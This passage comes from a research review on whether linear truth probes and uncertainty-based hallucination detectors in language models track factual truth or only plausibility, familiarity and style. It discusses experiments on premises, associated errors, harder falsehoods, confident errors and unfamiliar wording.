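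Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the science probe trained without premises, an unrelated fact moved the score about 0.9 times as far as a relevant one, and gibberish moved it slightly further than a relevant fact. Training with premises reduced both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so much of the movement may be noise that favours neither true nor false conclusions. Such noise would still make the score of any single statement less reliable.

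The paper's best evidence that models use the premises comes from changing the hidden states while leaving the text the same. In the 13B model, moving a premise's hidden states towards "false" along the probe's direction lowered the scores for conclusions the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores for conclusions it contradicted. The direction therefore plays some part in how the network gets from premises to conclusions.

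Whether a truth signal should follow the premises depends on what it is meant to measure. Bao and colleagues point out that a model can be faithful to a document even when it repeats a false claim from it. A signal of factual truth should classify "some dogs are cats" as false whatever the premises are, while a signal of support should classify it as supported if the premises support it.

A model's internal truth direction also changes most when the premises conflict with what sounds believable. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared the effect of random text with that of passages contradicting what models had learned. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the contradicting passages turned the truth direction 13 to 22 degrees further from its no-context position than random text did. The difference was smaller in other models, and in one it disappeared for some kinds of random text. A probe trained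 on statements without context may therefore be unreliable when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

### A model that always answers yes

Comparing a probe's score with and without the premises can show how much of the score depends on the conclusion alone. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* In each of 1,200 trials, they gave the model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The trials were built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Half the candidates were valid, and each invalid one differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. In 527 of the 600 invalid candidates, this change reversed a claim, for example by adding "not".

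The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a logistic regression probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 90%. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the other, repeating this for every structure, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the form of an argument. Scoring candidates by how many words they shared with the premises gave an AUROC of only 0.759. The probe's score was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and reached about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests the network computes the signal as it processes the text.

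Most of the signal was also present in the model's output. Just before answering, the model gives YES and NO a score each and picks the higher one. The margin is the YES score minus the NO score. Valid candidates usually had larger margins than invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but YES scored higher for every candidate. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change.

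Moving that threshold to a value fitted on other structures was alone enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it centred the margins on the original threshold. In the 4B and 8B versions of the model, the margin reached an AUROC of about 0.98, and the probe was only about 0.01 better, so the larger models' hidden states added little to their output scores.

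But the output scores depend on how the question is worded. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the model still ranked the candidates almost perfectly, but in reverse.

### Taking the premises away

An AUROC of 0.96 for judging whether conclusions follow from premises is not by itself good evidence of logical reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, and with premises from a different trial it reached 0.828. Unrelated premises support neither the original conclusion nor the altered one, so a probe that measured only support should have scored about 0.5.

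The result depended heavily on how the invalid candidates were made. When the change was a negation, the candidate alone gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.994 with the premises. Role swaps kept the same words but exchanged the participants, as in "the nurse informed the doctor" and "the doctor informed the nurse". For these, the candidate alone gave only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for the probe with premises. There were only 46 role swaps, but the gap is large.

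Villuri and colleagues attribute the score of 0.817 without premises to plausibility, but part of it could come from the word "not". If the original conclusions seldom contain that word, a probe can identify many of the altered ones by detecting it, without judging whether the claim is believable. The score is therefore best read as a measure of everything a probe can detect from the conclusion alone, including plausibility.

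The maze task removes both kinds of clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid, and the prompt lists its moves, such as three units left and two units up. The candidate gives a final position, such as $(-3, 2)$. Villuri and colleagues took the wrong candidates from the right positions in other trials with the same number of moves. Each position was therefore equally common among right and wrong candidates, and none looked more believable than another. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

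The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For mazes of two or three moves, the probe's AUROC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. For four to six moves, they fell to 0.581 and 0.538, close to chance. The 0.704 must come from comparing the candidate with the moves, because neither the candidate nor the moves are informative alone. The model may not have worked out the position, though, since checking whether a leftward move goes with a negative first coordinate would beat guessing. The low scores probably reflect the difficulty of the task for such a small model. In the 1.7B version, the margin alone reached 0.799.

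How much of the original 0.96 comes from the premises? Subtracting 0.817 makes their contribution look small, but AUROC becomes harder to raise as it approaches 1. Suppose that the sentence and the premises provide independent cues, that each cue follows bell curves of equal width for valid and invalid candidates, and that the probe combines them as well as possible. With $z = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$,

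$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_{\text{sentence}}^2 + z_{\text{premises}}^2$$

For the whole set, $z_{\text{both}}$ is 1.77 and $z_{\text{sentence}}$ is 0.90, which leaves 1.53 for the premises. The premises alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.94. By this measure, they supply about three quarters of the signal and the sentence supplies the rest. The sentence's share is 36% for negations and 3% for role swaps. These shares are rough, because the two cues may overlap and the whole set mixes several kinds of change.

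The estimate applies to a model that can at least partly follow the arguments. If a model could not follow them at all, the premises would contribute nothing, but a probe could still score about 0.93 on the negated conclusions.

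## Why do plausible falsehoods pass as true?

When a model answers a question from memory, it draws on associations with the person or thing in the question, not on premises that could be taken away. The same association can produce a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. A probe that detects a strong association would then classify both answers as true.

### Errors that draw on real associations

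Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that link to say that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as true, or that he was born there, which is false. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so the statement they count as true is also a plausible falsehood. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston might still say that she was born in Portland, an answer that depends little on her name.

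To sort real errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of … is". Earlier research had found that models recall such facts in three steps. The early layers gather information about the person in the hidden states over the name. Attention in the middle layers then carries it to the last token of the prompt, and the later layers extract the requested detail.

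Cheang and colleagues blocked the second step, so that later tokens could no longer draw on the name. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking, $P$, and after it, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. A wrong answer was classed as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

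LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. The split for Mistral-7B was similar. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so some unassociated errors must also depend on the name to a fair degree.

### What the detectors pick up

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B. The first three rows are for probes, which were trained separately for each kind of error on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers.

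| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state over the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Two rows in the right-hand column suggest that its scores don't reflect error detection. The model computes the hidden state over the name before it produces any answer, so a probe that reads this state can't be detecting whether the answer is true. Page views come from outside the model, and they do nearly as well. Both signals probably work because the model tends to be right about people who appear often in its training data. This is good evidence that familiarity with the subject can account for most of a detector's apparent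 success.

An overall score would hide the problem. If a single probe matched both figures in the first row, its AUROC on errors in their natural proportions would be about 0.89, even though it would be poor at detecting associated errors, which make up one in six. In practice, training on both kinds of error together lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

There is a risk of circularity here, because the labels already depend on how much each answer relies on the name. It is no surprise, for example, that attention from the name matters a great deal in associated errors, and Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer several measurements that played no part in the labelling:

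- Corrupting the hidden states over the name, or at the last token, had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and weaker effects on unassociated ones.
- The vectors over the name were about as long in associated errors as in correct answers. In unassociated errors they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers.
- At layer 25, hidden states at the last token formed a separate cluster for unassociated errors, while those for associated errors overlapped with correct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, the separation from correct answers was 0.40 and 0.002 respectively.

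These measurements are less independent than they look. If an answer depends heavily on a name, its hidden states will probably be specific to that name, whichever method detects the dependence. The probe's score is better evidence. The labelling doesn't prevent a network from representing truth along some other direction, and the probe could have learned that direction because it was trained on equal numbers of correct answers and associated errors. It still reached only 0.69. Balanced training should correct a probe that has merely picked up the wrong cue, so the weakness seems to lie in the hidden states.

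But 0.69 is clearly above chance (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). Cheang and colleagues also took the final token's hidden state only from the last layer, and a probe on an earlier layer might separate associated errors better. In the smallest Llama 2 model, truth probes on simple statements had been about 83% accurate at the middle layer and 71% at the last. The results therefore support the claim that these signals mostly track recall, but they don't rule out that the network has better information about truth.

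### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model's internal states are similar for associated errors and correct answers, it should be hard to train the model to refuse when it would make an associated error but still give correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tried this kind of training by pairing 1,000 errors with refusals and leaving 1,000 correct answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

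When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new examples of the same kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of these errors' hidden states, each of which carries information about a different person. Unassociated errors have similar hidden states because little information about the person reaches the final token, so the model can learn a general rule for refusing them.

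Associated errors also make up a larger share of errors about well-known people. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. People ask more often about well-known subjects, so a detector may do worse in everyday use than on a test full of obscure names.

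A subject's popularity is a much weaker predictor of whether an association leads to the right answer. Correct answers outnumbered associated errors by about five to one for the least popular subjects and by nearly four to one for the most popular. This explains why page views separate correct answers well from unassociated errors but are useless for separating them from associated ones.

### Harder false statements

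Probes that judge ready-made statements face a similar problem. Random substitution produces easy falsehoods, such as the flying zebra, so Servedio and colleagues replaced them with harder ones built from the same tables. For the statement "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", they put every other symbol in the table into the same template and used the model under test to compute the perplexity of each version.

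They kept a fact only if its true version was among the lowest tenth by perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then picked a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% higher than the true one's, favouring lower values. For tantalum, the original dataset's false symbol was Cs, which belongs to caesium, while the new dataset's was Tm, which has the same first letter as the correct symbol, Ta.

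The table shows the accuracy of probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, each tested on a topic absent from its training data.

| Topic | Original statements | Harder statements | Harder statements, after training on similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
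| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

The false statements in the harder set often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that used only likelihood would have done no better than chance. The probes' 74% accuracy is therefore further evidence that they detect more than likelihood. Still, accuracy fell by nine percentage points, which suggests that part of the original score came from easy falsehoods. Training on harder statements recovered only a third of the loss.

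Low perplexity is an imperfect guide to plausibility. Servedio and colleagues found that models consistently gave lower perplexity to certain values, whatever the subject of the sentence. One of their harder falsehoods gives the crocodile's habitat as "grassland/savanna", a common phrase in descriptions of animals, though grassland is an odd habitat for a crocodile. Falsehoods that people would find believable might lower accuracy further.

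A model's own mistakes are a more realistic source of believable falsehoods. Servedio and colleagues had Llama 2 answer trivia questions ten times each, and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged only 59% accuracy at layer 16, and adjusting the threshold didn't help. One probe gave "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" a score of 0.851, higher than the 0.794 for the true version with sheep's milk. Most familiar cheeses are made from cow's milk, so one would expect this mistake from a probe that tracks plausibility.

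The drop from 74% to 59% shouldn't be attributed entirely to plausibility, because the questions that best test plausible errors are also the ones where the model's knowledge is weakest. A model that answers a question correctly half the time doesn't reliably know the answer, and a probe can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

### Popular misconceptions

Some falsehoods are plausible because many people believe them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood under the training text. For example, GPT-3 wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it had learned very well what people write about mirrors. The paper distinguishes such answers from errors that occur because a model hasn't learned a task well enough, such as GPT-3's wrong product for 1,241 times 123.

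Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure. This would be expected if models that imitate text better also reproduce more misconceptions. However, for more than half the questions, Lin and colleagues had discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. Newer models have come close to the human score on a two-choice version of the test.

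Probes now appear to do well on these misconceptions too. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, paired each correct answer in TruthfulQA with a randomly chosen incorrect one and trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.915. *DePass* (2025) also reports that truth probes trained on TruthfulQA and a second dataset often exceed 90% accuracy in middle to late layers. If probes can tell misconceptions from facts this well, they seem to detect more than what people find believable.

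But these probes were trained and tested on the same datasets, and the true and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in style. The correct response to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so true answers contain more negations. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) classified answers using six such features, including negation, hedging and length, without using the questions. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval, another dataset that Aiersilan used, the same six features gave 0.973, mostly because the false answers were about five times as long as the true ones. Aiersilan's score of 0.998 on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

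Style explains less for TruthfulQA. If style and the probe's other cues are independent, as assumed in the earlier calculation for premises, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 that gets 0.715 from style would still need about 0.89 from the other cues. Those could include plausibility, truth, or stylistic differences that the six features miss.

To test whether probes use the style, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers about the same kinds of misconception, with the usual pattern reversed, and then checked the pairs. The false answers now had the negations, hedges and extra length, while the true ones were short, positive statements. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on all of TruthfulQA, picked the true answer in only 27% of pairs. Four of the eight other models also scored below 50%. Removing the most lopsided pairs from the training data raised the Llama probe's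 accuracy to 45%, still slightly worse than guessing.

The Llama probe also didn't do very well on naturally written questions, picking the true answer in 63% of pairs on neutral factual topics. Together with the reversed pairs, this suggests that a high score within TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a probe can recognise misconceptions elsewhere. Servedio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested probes on Llama 2's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy at layer 16 was between 51% and 52%, though the test was again harder because they selected questions that the model got right about half the time.

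### Confident and consistent errors

Many error detectors rely on the model's uncertainty rather than on probes. They flag an answer if the model gives it a low probability, or if the model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. These methods work well when the model spreads its probability over several answers, but they should fail when it gives a high probability to a single wrong answer.

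If a model gives a particular answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance that five samples all give that answer is $q^5$. At $q = 0.95$, all five give it 77% of the time, whether the answer is true or false. If the model is guessing and its most likely answer has $q = 0.3$, all five give that answer only about once in 400 attempts. Agreement therefore measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and it is a sign of truth only to the extent that its wrong answers vary from sample to sample.

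In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that the models could answer. They kept questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. In between 10% and 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was still above that threshold.

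These errors recurred more often than expected by chance. In one model, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction-tuned models assigned higher probabilities to their errors. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of errors had a probability above 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% were above 0.9. Detectors that measured variety among samples missed more errors than detectors based on probability.

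A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of plausible but wrong answers to questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. Under a similar instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

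*Illusions of Confidence?* reports that even when models answer a factual question correctly every time, their accuracy can collapse rapidly when the context contains mild interference. It proposes also checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with one another. That may be a better test of how stable an answer is, though a widespread misconception could still pass if the model's related answers are wrong in matching ways.

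Aiersilan's finding that sampling methods scored close to chance on every dataset should be left out of this comparison. The benchmark supplied the answers, but the samples were generated from the question alone, so each question's true and false answers got the same sampling score. As Aiersilan points out, this design was bound to make the methods look weak.

### Does the model simply believe these falsehoods?

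Much of this evidence could reflect errors in the model rather than in the probe. If a model has learned a misconception, a probe that scores the misconception as true may be correctly reading how the model classifies it. On this view, associated errors resemble correct answers because the model treats them as correct.

*Not One Belief* (2026) offers some support for the reply. It fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states in the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user's next message. The probe's readout moved with the answer the model kept. For associated errors, the answer's probability and the agreement among samples were both much closer to the values for correct answers than the values for guesses were, which the reply also predicts.

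The reply fits other cases badly. In the Roquefort example, the probe accepted both a sentence attributing the cheese to cow's milk and one attributing it to sheep's milk. It then scored a reordered version of the sheep's milk sentence at only 0.488, just on the "false" side. A score that changes with word order is hard to describe as the model's belief about cheese. These are only a few examples, but the probe they come from was wrong about 40% of the time.

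Confident errors on known facts are a second difficulty. To exclude cases in which a model takes the wrong answer to be true, Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers first. In *HACK*, they also checked that the model had the knowledge by shifting its hidden states away from the average for errors and towards the average for correct answers. This shift can bring out a fact the model has but can't supply one it lacks. It corrected 13–21% of errors on questions the model had earlier answered reliably, but only 5–7% on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained. A defender of the reply could also say that the introduction changed what the model believed for the length of the prompt.

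Cheang and colleagues did not measure whether LLaMA's wrong answers persist when the question is reworded, so their results don't show whether belief explains the associated errors. If LLaMA names the wrong father for someone under every wording, the probe may be detecting what the model believes. But if other prompts produce the right name, the correct fact is stored in the network and the probe is missing it. Both kinds of case probably occur among the 1,406 errors, in unknown proportions.

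## Which true statements are missed?

A detector that accepts falsehoods because they are plausible should also reject truths because they are implausible. Researchers have studied missed truths much less than accepted falsehoods. Most of the relevant experiments use truths that are unfamiliar because of odd wording ("In France, Paris is") or an obscure subject ("Tiztoutine is in Morocco"), rather than truths that contradict expectation, such as the fact that Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid.

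A probe could miss these truths for different reasons. Odd wording may prevent the model from interpreting a sentence correctly, and the model may never have learned where an obscure town is. The Cleopatra sentence is easy to read and its subjects are famous, so if a probe labels it false, implausibility is a much better explanation.

### Odd wording

Haller and colleagues changed the wording of statements while trying to keep their content. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, TruthfulQA, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU, with each question joined to one of its candidate answers. They altered the text in five ways:

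- They made between one and five random typing errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation, from every 25 characters down to every five.
- They moved the parts of the sentence around, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They machine-translated the text into French and Spanish.
- They negated it, which reverses whether it is true.

The measure of unfamiliarity was average perplexity. Across twelve versions of the true-false set, it had a correlation of −0.69 with counts of six-token sequences in OLMo's training data, so it is a usable but rough substitute for those counts.

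Haller and colleagues also trained a new probe on each altered version of the data. A probe trained on ordinary sentences might fail on odd ones just because it had never seen any. If a new probe fails too, the hidden states themselves probably separate true from false less clearly.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true-false statements, but their scores fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means that AUROC fell faster.

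| Dataset | The two probes | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| True-false statements | −0.43 to −0.46 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 to −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 to −0.87 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.76 to −1.89 | −1.95 |

The decline varied a lot between models. On the true-false statements, the neural-network probe's slope was −1.53 for the 70B Llama but only −0.07 for the 4B Gemma 3. A flat slope can mean that a signal is robust or that it was weak to begin with. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at 0.59. The linear probe on the 4B Gemma may also have started out weak, since its slope was zero to two decimal places on all four datasets.

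Perplexity doesn't explain all of the loss in performance. For typing errors, punctuation and word order, the neural-network probe's AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC sharply with no measurable rise in perplexity, though a probe that relied on likelihood alone should have performed well on the translations. Negation changed neither the probe's AUROC nor perplexity, but P(True) got noticeably worse on negated statements.

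### Were the altered sentences harder to understand?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training data. But the models may also have failed to understand some of the altered sentences, a possibility the study did not test separately. A single wrong character can make a true statement false, for example by changing tantalum's symbol, Ta, to thulium's, Tm. Inserting punctuation after every fifth character breaks up most words, and machine translation introduces mistakes.

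One control rules out the possibility that Llama simply didn't know the answers. Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these, but it fell at least as fast as on the full set, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for the neural-network probe. However, Llama had answered the questions in their original form, so this doesn't show that it understood the altered ones.

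The changes in word order are the most convincing evidence because they leave every word unchanged. A more direct check would be to ask the model to rewrite each altered statement in ordinary English, then score the probe only on the statements the model restored correctly. If AUROC still fell, poor comprehension would be an unlikely explanation.

The experiment also leaves open whether odd wording makes truths look false. Suppose that it lowered every score by the same amount. A new probe would simply adopt a lower threshold, and AUROC would not change at all. The fall in AUROC means instead that true and false statements became harder to tell apart. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold lies halfway between them, the share of truths that the probe misses is

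$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The probe misses 11% of true statements at an AUROC of 0.96 and 32% at 0.75, and it accepts the same share of falsehoods in each case. A bias against unfamiliar wording would instead make it miss more truths and accept fewer falsehoods. Detecting that bias would require applying a probe trained on ordinary sentences to oddly worded ones without adjusting its threshold. The low score for the reordered Roquefort sentence is the kind of error the bias would produce, but it is only one case.

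### Do well-covered topics hold up better?

If familiarity makes a truth signal more robust, the signal should weaken less when the wording changes on topics that are common in the training data. Haller and colleagues found no such pattern across MMLU topics. High school US history has a low perplexity of 6.3 but a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering has a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20.

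Those two topics are a poor comparison, because the history questions are about twelve times as long and the engineering probe started at an AUROC of only 0.64. But the pattern also holds among the 15 topics with short questions and a starting AUROC of at least 0.80. Their slopes have a correlation of 0.89 with their original perplexity, so the more predictable topics tended to have steeper slopes.

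This reversal could be a product of how the slopes are measured. Some of them are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor, so they probably measure loss per unit of perplexity. Suppose that every topic loses the same amount of AUROC, $\Delta$, and that the alterations multiply perplexity by the same factor $k$. A topic with original perplexity $\mathrm{PPL}_0$ then has the slope

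$$\beta = -\frac{\Delta}{(k-1)\,\mathrm{PPL}_0}$$

and multiplying each slope by its topic's perplexity should give a constant. For the 15 topics, the product is between −7 and −12, and for most of them it is close to −11. They may all have lost about the same amount, then. The 70B Llama's steep slope could have a similar explanation, if that model finds ordinary text more predictable than smaller models do.

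Even so, equal losses are evidence against a simple familiarity explanation, which predicts smaller losses for well-covered topics. The evidence would be stronger with a better measure of coverage, because perplexity and sequence counts reflect how common a question's phrasing is. A stock phrase from medical exams can occur thousands of times even if the fact being tested does not appear often.

### Obscure subjects

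The model may never have learned the relevant fact about an obscure subject. In that case, $\tau$ in the earlier score $\tau T + \kappa C$ is close to zero, and the verdict depends on the cue. "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" might then pass because the name sounds North African, while a true statement about a town with a misleading name would fail. Neither verdict would show how the probe handles facts the model has learned.

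Cheang and colleagues found that models answered a low share of questions about little-known people correctly, which suggests that models often lack such facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%, and checked where the first token of the true answer ranked among all possible tokens. For questions about obscure subjects, that token ranked outside the top 100 in 19% of cases in one model and 35% in another, compared with fewer than 8.3% of cases for common facts. A low rank makes it less likely that the model knew the answer and narrowly preferred another, though it doesn't prove that the fact is absent from the network.

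*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that models recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it. A probe that responds to a recognisable name could therefore label claims as true when the model has no means of checking them.

A subject's popularity doesn't affect all models equally. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 200 subjects from each of three popularity bands, defined by how many statements Wikidata has about each subject. DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its claims that were correct) rose from 37% in the least popular band to 48% in the most popular, and its recall (the share of the known facts that it produced) rose from 35% to 47%. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 9% in every band, and its precision fell slightly, from 46% to 43%. Results on obscure truths from one model may therefore not apply to another.

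### Probes that can answer "neither"

An ordinary probe has to classify a statement as true or false even if the model knows nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, proposed a third option. On their definition, a statement $\phi$ is true for a model if the model's knowledge $K$ gives it enough support, and false if $K$ gives enough support to its negation. It is neither if both fall short:

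$$P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad P(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi$$

where $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are the thresholds for sufficient support. A true statement about the world can thus be "neither" for a particular model. If a model never encountered Bissau in training, it has no basis for judging which country the city is in.

It is hard to know what a model has never encountered, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names and used them in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They made similar statements about drugs and word meanings. The researchers generated the names from the letter patterns of real ones and checked that none already existed.

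The sAwMIL method examines every token in a statement, because the last token may not be the informative one. It trains three linear classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and then converts their scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains two labels, the classification is uncertain.

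Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this with older probes on 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. To let the older probes abstain too, they treated a statement as "neither" unless conformal prediction left exactly one of "true" and "false". The mass-mean probe still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, so a confident classification evidently doesn't require the model to have any information about whether the statement is true.

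The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so a low truth score does not necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false. If a detector rejects the true statement "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" because the model has no information about the town, the sensible response is to look it up. A "false" verdict would instead suggest that the model has evidence against the statement.

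But invented statements are an imperfect substitute for obscure truths. Llama 3.1 8B gives place names an average probability of 0.24 in true city statements and 0.02 in invented ones. A "neither" classifier might therefore detect strange words instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed, such as events from after a model's training data ends. Real but little-known towns would be another good test, because some people use their names routinely.

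### Changing what counts as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much a linear probe's judgements change when its training labels change. They trained the probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled one group of statements that were neither true nor false as "true", retrained the probe and counted how many judgements changed. They did this with invented statements and with statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

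Relabelling the invented statements changed up to 40% of truth judgements, and word definitions were among the worst affected. Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues concluded that the stability of these judgements depends more on the content's familiarity than on its linguistic form.

Their later version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found much smaller changes across 21 models. It used the sAwMIL probe and measured retractions, the true statements that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected, as a share of those originally accepted. Its counts, pooled across the models, give these rates:

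| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, modelled on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, modelled on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

For cities, the familiar fictional statements caused more retractions than the invented ones. For word definitions, all four groups had about the same effect, even though one consisted of random numbers. Unfamiliarity therefore explains little of the instability in this version.

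The choice of probe makes a much larger difference. With a mass-mean probe, relabelling invented word definitions led to retraction rates of 13% and 20%, compared with 12% for fictional ones and 79% for random activations. That probe's direction depends on the average of the "true" class, so adding any unusual group to the class shifts the direction towards that group. Dies and colleagues attribute these large changes to the probe, not to the language models. The original 40% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models' representations of truth are unstable.

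Unfamiliar text had a clearer effect on the models' own answers. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements from one of the groups at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate was above 50% after invented statements and 27% after the full set of fictional ones. The effect is large, but it concerns how a model responds to a strange prompt. A person who had just read 100 claims about nonexistent towns might also hesitate to call the next claim true.

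Rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were a theme among the retractions in 15 of the 21 models, technical terms in 12, and ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, in ten. These may not be the truths that probes are most likely to miss, because a language model proposed the themes after being instructed to look for rarity, technicality and ambiguity. The study also doesn't report how common such words were among the truths that stayed stable.

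### Surprising truths

Results on rare words and invented towns are weak evidence about truths that are surprising because of their content. No published test of truth probes appears to isolate such truths. The harder statements that Servedio and colleagues built don't isolate them either, because they made the false statements more believable and kept only true ones that were highly predictable to the model.

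The nearest evidence comes from models' answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 peer-reviewed findings about the effects of policies and classifies them by whether they match what an informed layperson would expect. One counterintuitive finding is that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare increased lateness. For 26 of these findings, four models had to say whether the outcome went up, went down or did not change significantly.

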